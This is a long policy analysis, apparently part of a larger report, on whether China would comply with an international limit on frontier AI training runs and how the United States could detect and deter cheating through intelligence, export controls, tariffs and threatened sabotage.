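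In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. One producer said local officials phoned before inspections so that the factory could shut and the workers could hide.

The Chinese government's first response was weak. Its inspectors visited more than a thousand businesses in 2018 and reported illegal use at only ten. The government later added monitoring and laboratories, and in 2020 a court in Zhejiang sent the head of an insulation company to prison for ten months.

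CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. Sunyoung Park and colleagues, in *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China* (2021), estimated that the region released about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than its yearly average in 2014–2017. Worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Exposure may not explain the whole decline. Emissions of related chemicals had started to fall a year or two earlier, so production may already have been shrinking when the scientists published.

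Nobody has produced evidence that China's leaders ordered or wanted the cheating. It looks like a failure of control, and outside evidence probably helped to correct it. But it went on for about five years, and foreign scientists caught it only because the gas, unlike a training run, drifts across borders. Beijing also had little reason to protect a few makers of cheap foam, and it might treat a leading AI laboratory very differently.

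### Which Chinese bodies could enforce an AI limit?

China already requires some AI companies to get clearance before they release a product. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and how the system works, and can suspend the service. According to Asia Society, this filing system is the main clearance mechanism for such services.

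The government could therefore require a safety test before release by adding one to an existing procedure. But the 2023 rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. They also don't limit the size of training runs or require companies to report them.

Other agencies would have to fill these gaps. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, oversees investment in data centres. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the police enforce network security. The state also owns the electricity grid. A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs well over 100 megawatts, so officials should be able to find every data centre large enough for a frontier training run, even if they don't know what each is doing.

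China lacks a single body that can both judge frontier models and give orders. Asia Society finds that the institutes with technical skill have little authority, while the powerful agencies can't evaluate the models themselves. It finds much the same problem in the United States. Chinese testers also seem to work less closely with their country's AI companies than the American government's testers do with theirs. The diplomats and trade officials who would negotiate a limit can't direct the planners, the security services or the armed forces, and the military has its own channel for tracking and using frontier AI. A promise by the Foreign Ministry would therefore have little effect until the party leadership ordered everyone else to carry it out.

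### How fast could Beijing act?

Once the leadership gave that order, companies would have few ways to resist. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the financial technology company Ant Group, criticised financial regulators in a speech. The next month regulators halted Ant's stock market debut, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale. According to Wang, Chinese founders have learned from such cases that the state decides what AI is for.

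The party also has people inside companies. Many large firms have party committees, and since 2021 a state-backed fund has held 1 percent of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and can appoint a director. So if Xi wanted Chinese laboratories to limit training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP, officials could probably tell all of them within a week, without waiting for a legislature or a court. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that the US government can also move fast, but a general limit on training would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

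It is easier to make companies stop an activity than to keep them from resuming it. China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful test because mining, like AI training, uses large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had 46 percent of the world's mining power in April 2021. Beijing cracked down in May and June, and by July the recorded share was zero. In September it was back to 22 percent. Some miners had probably never stopped and had only disguised their location. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, since its chips usually have to sit close together with very fast connections, whereas miners can scatter their machines across warehouses. Still, thousands of people ignored a clear order from China's leaders against a business they openly disliked.

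### Local protection and captured regulators

The careers of provincial and city officials have long depended on growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both, along with prestige. Anhui province has promoted the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, has built much of its development plan around data centres. A local official who heard about a forbidden training run might warn the company before telling Beijing.

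Air pollution data suggest how common this can be. Michael Greenstone and colleagues, in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), studied what happened when China replaced manual pollution reports with automatic monitors that sent readings straight to the central government. Reported levels of one common pollutant immediately rose by 35 percent, because local officials had been understating the pollution and the new equipment made that much harder.

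That is encouraging for an AI limit, because it suggests a fairly cheap remedy for weak control. Meters on power lines or chips could report directly to Beijing, and perhaps to foreign inspectors, though they would not help against a training run that Beijing itself wanted to hide.

A related danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. In China the state has a large stake in the industry's success, and the planning commission that would help police data centres is also responsible for getting more of them built. Companies can also be slow to cooperate. According to Asia Society, firms reportedly resisted when the National Data Administration, a newer agency under the commission, began to inventory corporate data. An inventory of training runs would cover even more sensitive information.

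### Who could expose a breach?

A Chinese engineer who learned of an illegal training run could safely report it only to the authorities. In 2019 China's cabinet, the State Council, called for a system to protect and reward employees who report their companies' violations to regulators. Such a system might help expose a laboratory that was deceiving Beijing, but it would not give the engineer a safe way to report a run that Beijing had approved.

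Disclosing information outside official channels is dangerous. Since May 2024, the law on state secrets has also covered "work secrets", unclassified information that could do harm if leaked. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law widened the definition of spying to include passing on any documents or data related to national security. An engineer who told a foreign reporter the size of a training run could face years in prison.

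Few reporters could publish the story anyway. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 50 journalists in Chinese jails in December 2024, more than in any other country. Wang describes how the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University law professor who had criticised surveillance, and suspended her account. The government has also imprisoned human rights lawyers and crushed most independent campaign groups. Chinese people can complain online about scams or lost jobs, but they have no independent organisations that could turn a complaint about the state into a public campaign.

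Courts are a weak alternative. They answer to the party, though they do rule against companies. One recently held that a firm broke the law by dismissing a worker because AI had taken over the job. Citizens can also sue government agencies over many decisions, but the Administrative Litigation Law bars suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and that exclusion would probably cover a secret military model. American judges are also reluctant to interfere in such matters, so the two countries differ less here than they do over the press.

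Fear of prison could make a forbidden programme much easier to keep secret. If 500 people each had a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, it would almost certainly come out. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the programme would have about a 61 percent chance of staying secret all year. Both individual risks are invented figures. But the critics are clearly right that the Chinese government has less to fear from its own people than the American government does. Foreign intelligence would have to uncover much of what Chinese insiders were too afraid to reveal.

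### When would China's leaders want to comply?

The party has spent decades making sure that nothing in China becomes powerful enough to escape its control, and it could come to see frontier AI as a threat to that control. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, already covers the risks of losing control over AI and of people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Some of the country's best-known computer scientists, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have joined Western colleagues in proposing red lines for AI development.

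These are still mostly words. Wang argues that for Beijing, "AI safety" means above all ideological control and regime security. A leader could hold that view and support strict rules for chatbots while pushing ahead with larger models. Concern for the regime would also become a concern about larger models if a Chinese model did something its developers couldn't stop, particularly if it threatened the party's own information systems.

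McGuire thinks Beijing currently fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears AI itself. China could still accept a limit, because a country that is behind gains from a ceiling that its rival reaches first. That would also give China a reason not to wreck the agreement by getting caught cheating. Compliance might be easy at first, since a laboratory without enough chips to reach a ceiling can't break it. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms will have.

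Early compliance would therefore be weak evidence of what China would do later, once Chinese companies had the chips to exceed the ceiling and believed that one more large training run would put them ahead. Beijing's willingness to restrain them then might depend on whether its leaders had heard about accidents in Chinese laboratories. The local officials who understated the smog would have just as much reason to hide those accidents.

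## Can intelligence collection detect cheating in a closed society?

If fear keeps Chinese engineers quiet, the United States would have to learn of a forbidden training run in some other way. The United States and the Soviet Union relied solely on national technical means to verify their first few nuclear arms treaties, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). These are a state's own methods of remote collection, such as satellites and signals interception, which don't require the other side's help. Washington also has spies and hackers, and it could offer protection to Chinese insiders.

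In the simple model of cheating, with the gain g and the loss L both at 10, the probability of detecting a Chinese violation has to rise from 0.3 to above 0.5 to deter cheating. American intelligence therefore doesn't have to learn as much about China as China can learn from American newspapers. It also doesn't have to match the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). But the agency has inspectors, while an intelligence service would be working from outside.

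### Buildings, electricity and chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the fullest survey of possible methods. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Their methods that need no cooperation include satellite photographs, thermal images, power grid surveillance, intercepted communications, human sources and payment tracing. They rate most of these as feasible within a year, but they have low confidence in the ratings and assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

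Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment, generators and substations around a large data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how the research group Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the method gave 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. That range would leave an analyst uncertain by a factor of 2.5 about how quickly a site could reach a training ceiling.

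Photographs taken during construction can also show how many rows of equipment a building will hold. Once the roof is on, ordinary satellite images can't show the chips or what they are computing. According to the study, analysts probably couldn't find even very large data centres from photographs alone unless they already knew where to look, because many look like other industrial sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about finding sites. They think satellites can reliably spot an unconcealed data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. But the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single test, in which a program recognised every data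 centre above that level and missed all four below it.

Nobody in that test was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government that was trying could keep a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret, though they think the upper end would be difficult. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that a government could put the data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant so that its electricity use attracts less notice.

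China has not hidden most of its data centres. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, describes a national network of more than 250 AI data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports 633 large data centres of all kinds in 2023. An American analyst would therefore have to work out which of several hundred known buildings, if any, was being used to break the rules. Thermal images and electricity use could show that a building was busy, but they would not prove a violation, because chips also draw power and give off heat when answering customers' questions.

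Records can also help trace AI chips to their owners. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would still have no known owner after further work. A secret training run would need only some of those chips, but one government would have to gather them.

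Customs records would help detect cheating if a country imported far more chips than its known data centres needed, but smuggling makes those records less reliable. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Several hundred thousand chips could fill a frontier data centre, though 10,000 would be only a minor problem. Chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers never pass through customs, so analysts would have to estimate the factories' output.

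### Messages, networks and people

During the Cold War, the United States intercepted the measurements that Soviet missiles radioed to the ground during test flights. The SALT II treaty of 1979 prohibited encrypting those signals where it would impede verification. An AI training run sends out no comparable signal, because its data travels through cables inside a building. But somebody has to order the chips, arrange the electricity and tell local officials not to ask questions. Intercepted calls about these arrangements could reveal intent, which a photograph can't, but the people involved might avoid discussing them by phone.

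Hackers could get better evidence. A data centre's logs record how many chips worked on a job and for how long, which gives the size of the run. American intelligence has broken into Chinese technology companies before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by newspapers in 2014 described how the National Security Agency entered the servers of the telecommunications company Huawei. But a secret project could keep its machines off the internet. Hacking is also provocative, because a hacker who can read a laboratory's logs may be able to steal its model or sabotage the run, and Beijing could not know that verification was the only purpose.

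A human source could explain what a run was for and who had approved it. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would be critical if countries needed verification soon, because neither requires new technology. They propose guaranteeing asylum to people who report violations and creating reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They also propose that international inspectors interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees of safety.

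Those interviews would need Beijing's permission, and Beijing could refuse or choose which staff were interviewed. The United States could talk to Chinese researchers who had emigrated or were abroad for a conference, but China can limit that too. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to America. Asylum also does little to protect an engineer's parents who are still in China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

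Still, a small change in each person's willingness to talk could matter. If 500 people know about a secret programme and each has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent. If asylum and a safe channel doubled each person's chance to 0.2 percent, the overall chance would rise to 63 percent. Over three months, the same doubling would raise it only from 12 to 22 percent. An asylum offer would therefore be much more useful against a programme that lasted for years than against a single training run.

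### Published models and papers

Chinese companies publish a surprising amount about their AI models. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations (FLOP). DeepSeek also reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. Dividing the operations by the chip time gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, which is believable for the chips DeepSeek named.

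This kind of check can catch a careless lie, but a company that wanted to hide a large training run could publish consistent figures for a smaller one, or publish nothing. Silence can also raise suspicion, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

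Analysts could also test a released model to judge whether the declared compute could have produced it. The answer would often be disputed, because better training methods can have the same effect as more chips. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the head of the American company Scale AI said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips, which American export controls barred it from buying. Others credited DeepSeek's engineers. Analysts may also have fewer models to test in future. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

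### What outsiders have found, and how late

Outsiders have repeatedly found large facilities that the Chinese government wanted to keep secret. In 2018, while officials were still denying that they held Uyghurs in mass detention camps in Xinjiang, researchers located camps by comparing satellite photographs with public construction tenders. In 2021, independent analysts used commercial satellite images to find more than a hundred missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen. Domes covered many of the holes, and their regular spacing helped the analysts identify the silos. The photographs couldn't show how many silos would hold missiles.

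Documents have leaked too. The Xinjiang Police Files, which news organisations published in May 2022, included internal speeches by senior officials and photographs of more than 2,800 detainees. A hacker had taken them from police computers in two counties. In February 2024 someone posted contracts and chat logs from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign targets for the police and the intelligence services. These leaks show that secrecy in China is far from complete, even inside the security services.

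The police files are weaker evidence that the United States would hear of a training run in time. The newest files dated from 2018, and the world saw them about four years later. Hundreds of local offices had helped to run the detention campaign, and any of them could have leaked, whereas a secret AI project might occupy one building. The i-Soon leak is a closer comparison, but nobody could have planned on it.

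The record of American spying in China is worse. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that between late 2010 and the end of 2012 China killed at least a dozen of the CIA's sources and imprisoned others, 18 to 20 people in all. One was reportedly shot in front of colleagues. Investigators disagreed about whether a mole had betrayed the sources or China had broken into the system they used to contact the agency. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, later pleaded guilty to conspiring to spy for China and was sentenced to 19 years, but prosecutors didn't publicly tie him to the deaths.

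William Burns, then the agency's director, said in 2023 that it had made progress in rebuilding, but outsiders can't tell how much. The losses also matter for an asylum programme, because an engineer deciding whether to trust an American reporting channel would have good reason to consider what happened to people who used an earlier one.

Other closed states have hidden small programmes for years. The Soviet germ programme is the extreme case, but Syria's reactor at al-Kibar may be a better guide to a hidden data centre. According to American officials, construction began in 2001. The builders enclosed the reactor in a plain, box-shaped building and ran cooling water to and from the Euphrates through underground pipes. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but hadn't recognised it as a reactor. They identified it only in 2007, with the help of photographs taken inside,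 and Israel bombed it that September.

In November 2010, North Korea showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with what it said were 2,000 working centrifuges for enriching uranium. It said the work had started in April 2009. Yongbyon was one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, and satellites had photographed the building many times, but no outsider had publicly identified what was inside. Outsiders would have the same difficulty identifying a forbidden training run in a known Chinese data centre.

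### Iraq and the cost of false alarms

Intelligence agencies can also report violations that don't exist. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and accounts from human sources to the UN Security Council. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The American-led group that then searched the country found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

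Analysts expected Iraq to cheat, so they read ambiguous signs as evidence of cheating, and the different kinds of evidence seemed to confirm one another. They treated a tanker truck near some bunkers as a sign of chemical weapons, though it could have been there in case of fire. The main source for the claim about mobile germ laboratories, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball, later admitted that he had lied. The analysts' suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had hidden weapons in the early 1990s, but it made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

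An AI limit would give analysts many chances to repeat the mistake. Suppose that two of 600 large Chinese data centres are hosting forbidden runs, and that analysts have a 90 percent chance of flagging each of those two and a 5 percent chance of flagging each of the others. They would correctly flag about two sites and wrongly flag about 30. If Washington accused China over all of them, more than 90 percent of its accusations would be false.

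False alarms also make deterrence harder. If a government that obeys still faces a chance f of punishment, obeying is worth −f × L instead of zero. Cheating then pays less than obeying only if

p > (g + f × L) / (g + L)

With g and L both at 10 and f at 0.1, the required detection probability rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Washington could reduce f by demanding stronger evidence before accusing anyone, but it would miss more real violations.

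Even a correct accusation may fail to persuade people who can't see the evidence. Governments tend to publish their conclusions but withhold the proof, because a photograph from a secret satellite reveals how good the satellite is, and a quotation from a private meeting can get the source killed. According to Baker and colleagues, one weakness of intelligence is that third parties find it harder to check than other forms of verification. When the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, for example, outside seismologists could neither confirm the test nor rule it out.

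Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States published much of what it knew about Russia's plans. It was right, yet several allies doubted that a full invasion would come, partly because they remembered that American intelligence about Iraq's weapons had been wrong. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began. An ally deciding whether to give up trade with China over an alleged training run would have more reason to hesitate, because no invasion would follow to confirm the intelligence. American voters might hesitate too if retaliation raised prices and their government asked them to take the evidence on trust.

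### What each side can learn about the other

China can learn a great deal about American AI without spying, from published research, building permits, company announcements and testimony to Congress. In early 2025, campaigners had xAI's Memphis site photographed from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, when its permits allowed only 15. That count was public and could be read in Beijing, but nobody could charter a flight over a sensitive Chinese data centre and publish the pictures.

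Some of this openness helps Chinese companies compete, because they learn which methods work without paying for the failed experiments. Spying can reveal what companies don't publish. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report whose researchers learned that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. China's motive to steal grows stronger as American companies hold back more of their best models.

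Under an agreement, all this would have a benefit, though critics of an AI limit count it as a disadvantage. China could check American compliance with little effort, and a government that can see its rival obeying has less reason to cheat out of fear. If Chinese officials could see that no American company had started a run above the ceiling, they couldn't honestly tell Xi that China had to start one to keep up.

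The reassurance would be incomplete, because China couldn't easily see into a classified American facility. Soviet generals apparently didn't believe that the United States had ended its germ weapons programme in 1969. Making the United States more secretive, so that both sides were equally ignorant, wouldn't help. American intelligence would know no more about China, and China would be less sure that the United States was obeying. Deterrence depends on each side having a high enough probability of detecting cheating, but the two probabilities needn't be equal.

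### Getting from 0.3 to above 0.5

A modest addition to existing methods could make detection more likely than not. If those methods have a 0.3 chance of catching a forbidden run, adding an independent source with a 0.29 chance would raise the combined chance to just over half. The new source would have to notice the site, recognise the work as forbidden and report it before the run ended. A two-in-three chance of success at each step would give it an overall chance of about 0.3, which is just enough.

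Iraq showed that seemingly independent intelligence sources can share one mistaken assumption. They can also be exposed by the same security flaw. Some investigators believed that China broke into the system the CIA used to contact its agents. If so, the breach may have exposed many of them at once.

Intelligence collection could detect cheating on an AI limit only if the limit applied to training runs so large that they need a conspicuous site or a noticeable share of the country's chips. China's chip shortage would help, because diverting 100,000 chips from legal work for three months might raise rental prices or slow services. American analysts would also need a good map of Chinese data centres before the limit began, so that they could spot a new one, and at least one human or cyber source would have to reveal what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will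 be able to train one model across many small hidden sites, and that better methods will need less compute. Both changes would make detection harder.

China's leaders would also have to believe that the United States could catch them. Because American agencies keep their best methods secret, those leaders could underestimate the chance of being caught. Publishing an occasional success would raise their estimate but risk losing the source.

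A detection probability above 0.5 seems plausible if China had to build a very large new data centre for the forbidden work, because construction would take many months and satellites could photograph the site repeatedly. A probability that high is much harder to justify for a run inside an existing data centre with legal customers. Satellites would show nothing new there, and unless inspectors could go in, the United States would depend almost entirely on hackers and spies to learn what the chips were doing.

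## Can leverage make cheating too costly?

Catching China in a violation would achieve little if nobody responded. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in "After Detection—What?" (1961), an article about a proposed nuclear test ban. He argued that even near-certain detection won't deter a government that expects to discourage, dodge or absorb the response. The same reasoning gives supporters of an AI limit some hope, because a government with little to fear from its own courts and newspapers may still fear losing something that other countries control. Leverage is the ability to impose a penalty or withhold a benefit that the other side cares about.

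Iklé's RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) examined what might follow the discovery of a violation: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and steps that went further. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and thought sanctions would restrain cautious governments more than bold ones. He also doubted that restoring the old balance would deter much, because a cheat would gain if undetected and be no worse off than without the agreement if caught, which he called "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted punishment that left the violator worse off, but warned that inflicting it would require the injured country to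 spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

Forty years later, Roberts found few violators that had returned to compliance without a change of regime, and considered Iraq and North Korea the gravest failures. The verdict on Iraq now looks wrong, because the search after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles. The sanctions and inspections of the 1990s had probably achieved far more than outsiders could tell. North Korea fits Roberts's pessimism better. An American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to persuade its leaders to make concessions in the 1990s, but the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

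### A bigger penalty, if it comes

In the simple model of cheating, a government with a gain g of 10, a loss L of 10 and a 0.3 chance of detection expects +4 from cheating, so it cheats. If other countries raise L to 30, the threshold g/(g + L) falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The government now expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 from cheating, so it complies, even though its chance of detection is still 0.3.

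That calculation assumes that punishment always follows detection. Let c be the chance that it does. A government that gets caught and goes unpunished keeps its gain, so the expected value of cheating becomes

(1 − p × c) × g − p × c × L

With L at 30 and c at 0.5, this is 8.5 − 4.5 = +4, the same as when the penalty was 10 and certain, so tripling the penalty while halving the chance of it adds no deterrence. To deter a government with a 0.3 chance of being caught, c has to exceed 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. Deterrence depends on Beijing's estimate of c, which may differ from what Washington intends.

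The penalty would also have to be very large. If Beijing keeps a finished model worth 10, other countries would have to do damage worth 40 to leave Beijing 30 worse off.

### Do agreements make democracies complacent?

Some critics think a democracy would lose the will to respond to cheating as soon as it signed. Iklé cited Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from telling voters about German rearmament. If agreements lull the public like this, c will be low however strong the country is.

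Research on American defence budgets mostly suggests the opposite. *Superpower Arms Control*, edited by Carnesale and Haass (1987), is a collection of case studies for the American arms control agency. A review in *Foreign Affairs* reported that, on the book's evidence, agreements had not lulled the United States into spending less on defence, "quite the contrary". One reason is that presidents have to make concessions to win support for treaties. Before the Senate approved the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, military leaders obtained promises of continued underground testing, and the country carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird tied his support for the SALT agreements to money for new submarines and bombers.

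The naval treaties are a counterexample. After 1922 the United States let its fleet fall below the agreed limits and didn't commit to building up to them until 1934, though tight budgets and then the Depression were partly responsible. A country can also keep spending but lose the particular ability it has given up, as the US Army did with the missiles the INF Treaty banned.

An AI limit would probably resemble the test ban more than the naval treaties, because AI companies would still have customers and competitors. Under a training ceiling, they could still build data centres and sell access to existing models, so most of what they needed to resume larger training runs would stay in use.

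### Resuming development

The simplest response to a Chinese breach would be for American companies to start the training runs they had given up. No ally would have to agree. A company could move chips from answering customers' questions to training, and might have a larger model within a few months. But if Congress had written the ceiling into law, it would have to suspend that law first.

In Iklé's terms, this only restores the old balance, but it could still hurt the country that is behind. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, the American total peaks at seven times the Chinese total in 2027. China would lose a good deal if an agreement had held back a rival with that advantage and the rival then resumed, but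 much less if China had nearly caught up.

Beijing might doubt a US threat to resume AI development if China cheated. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, quoted by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. A president would be asking them to accept a danger that the agreement was supposed to reduce. But the companies would be eager to resume, and a proven Chinese breach would give them their best argument yet for speed. This is probably the most credible threat the United States could make, but carrying it out would be bad because both countries would then be building the models they had thought too dangerous.

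China would also get some of the American gain. Chinese developers can copy some of a new American model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters later quoted a US official who called this the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies could keep the new model to themselves, but they would then give up the revenue that made them want to build it.

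### Chips and chipmaking tools

The United States can also tighten its export controls, or relax them as a reward. Beijing cares about these controls. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

A ban on new chip sales works slowly, because the chips already in China keep running. Suppose Chinese companies have a million advanced chips and buy another 500,000 a year. Three months after a cut-off, which is long enough for a large training run, they have 11 percent fewer chips than they would otherwise have had. After two years, they have 50 percent fewer. A ban on chipmaking tools takes even longer to reduce the chip supply, though toolmakers can immediately withhold the spare parts and expert maintenance that the tools need.

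A cloud company can cut off a customer in a day, but Washington can't recall a chip that an American company has sold to China. Letting Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres that American companies control would therefore give Washington a threat it could carry out faster than if they bought the chips. The drawback is that Chinese companies would have more compute until Washington cut them off.

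The November 2026 rule on remote access helps make such a threat possible. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Officials can make these licences depend on compliance with an AI limit.

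The United States would need Dutch and Japanese help to restrict chipmaking tools, because companies in those countries make some of the most important ones. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, notes that nearly 30 percent of sales at the Dutch toolmaker ASML go to Chinese customers, and asks why the Dutch should give up those sales while Washington sells exemptions. Roberts describes a similar problem in arms control, where Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments little in Iraq's. The Netherlands might likewise not feel threatened by one illegal training run in China.

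### Tariffs and wider trade

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries. Such pressure gives China a reason to sign only if signing ends the pressure. Washington could then hold the threat in reserve in case China broke the agreement.

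Washington could also threaten trade unrelated to AI. A president can announce a tariff in an afternoon, and exporters start losing orders within weeks. China sells so much abroad that the damage could be large, but its goods can reach American buyers through other countries. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes supply chains that absorbed earlier tariffs and rerouted around them. Tariffs also raise prices for American shoppers, who may care more about those prices than about a training run in China.

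*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that existential risks can't become bargaining chips. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country. This suspicion is a good reason to keep tariffs out of an exchange of information about accidents, which requires little of either side. A binding limit is harder to separate from economic pressure, because a government that rules out every economic penalty for cheating has to rely on resuming the race or using force.

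### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if a rival were building AI strong enough to dominate a great power, that power would disable the project first, through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, in the extreme, a physical attack on data centres. Knowing that the other could do this, neither side would make a reckless bid for dominance. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because neither could survive a war.

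Economic penalties deter cheating on an AI limit only if they outweigh the value of the finished model. Sabotage during training has the advantage of stopping the cheater from getting the model at all. The attack has to come early, because a finished model can be copied to many places.

But the analogy with nuclear weapons is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under this proposal, a government would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence about what was happening inside a building. Jason Ross Arnold has called this an observability problem, and it could be serious, because false alarms may far outnumber real violations. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have also criticised the proposal. An attack on a Chinese data centre could start a war, and Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that an American president would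 risk war over a training run.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, is thought to have wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, yet Iran kept enriching uranium. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have correctly replied to critics that deterrence can work without perfect information. But American data centres are easier to find than Chinese ones, so China could also threaten to sabotage them if the United States cheated, or if Beijing wrongly believed it was cheating.

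### What China could do in return

China can punish the United States too, chiefly through rare earths. These metals go into the magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines, and China Focus puts China's share of the world's supply at roughly 70 percent. In April 2025, during a tariff fight, Beijing began requiring export licences for several of them. The resulting shortage of magnets shut a Ford factory in Chicago for a week that May.

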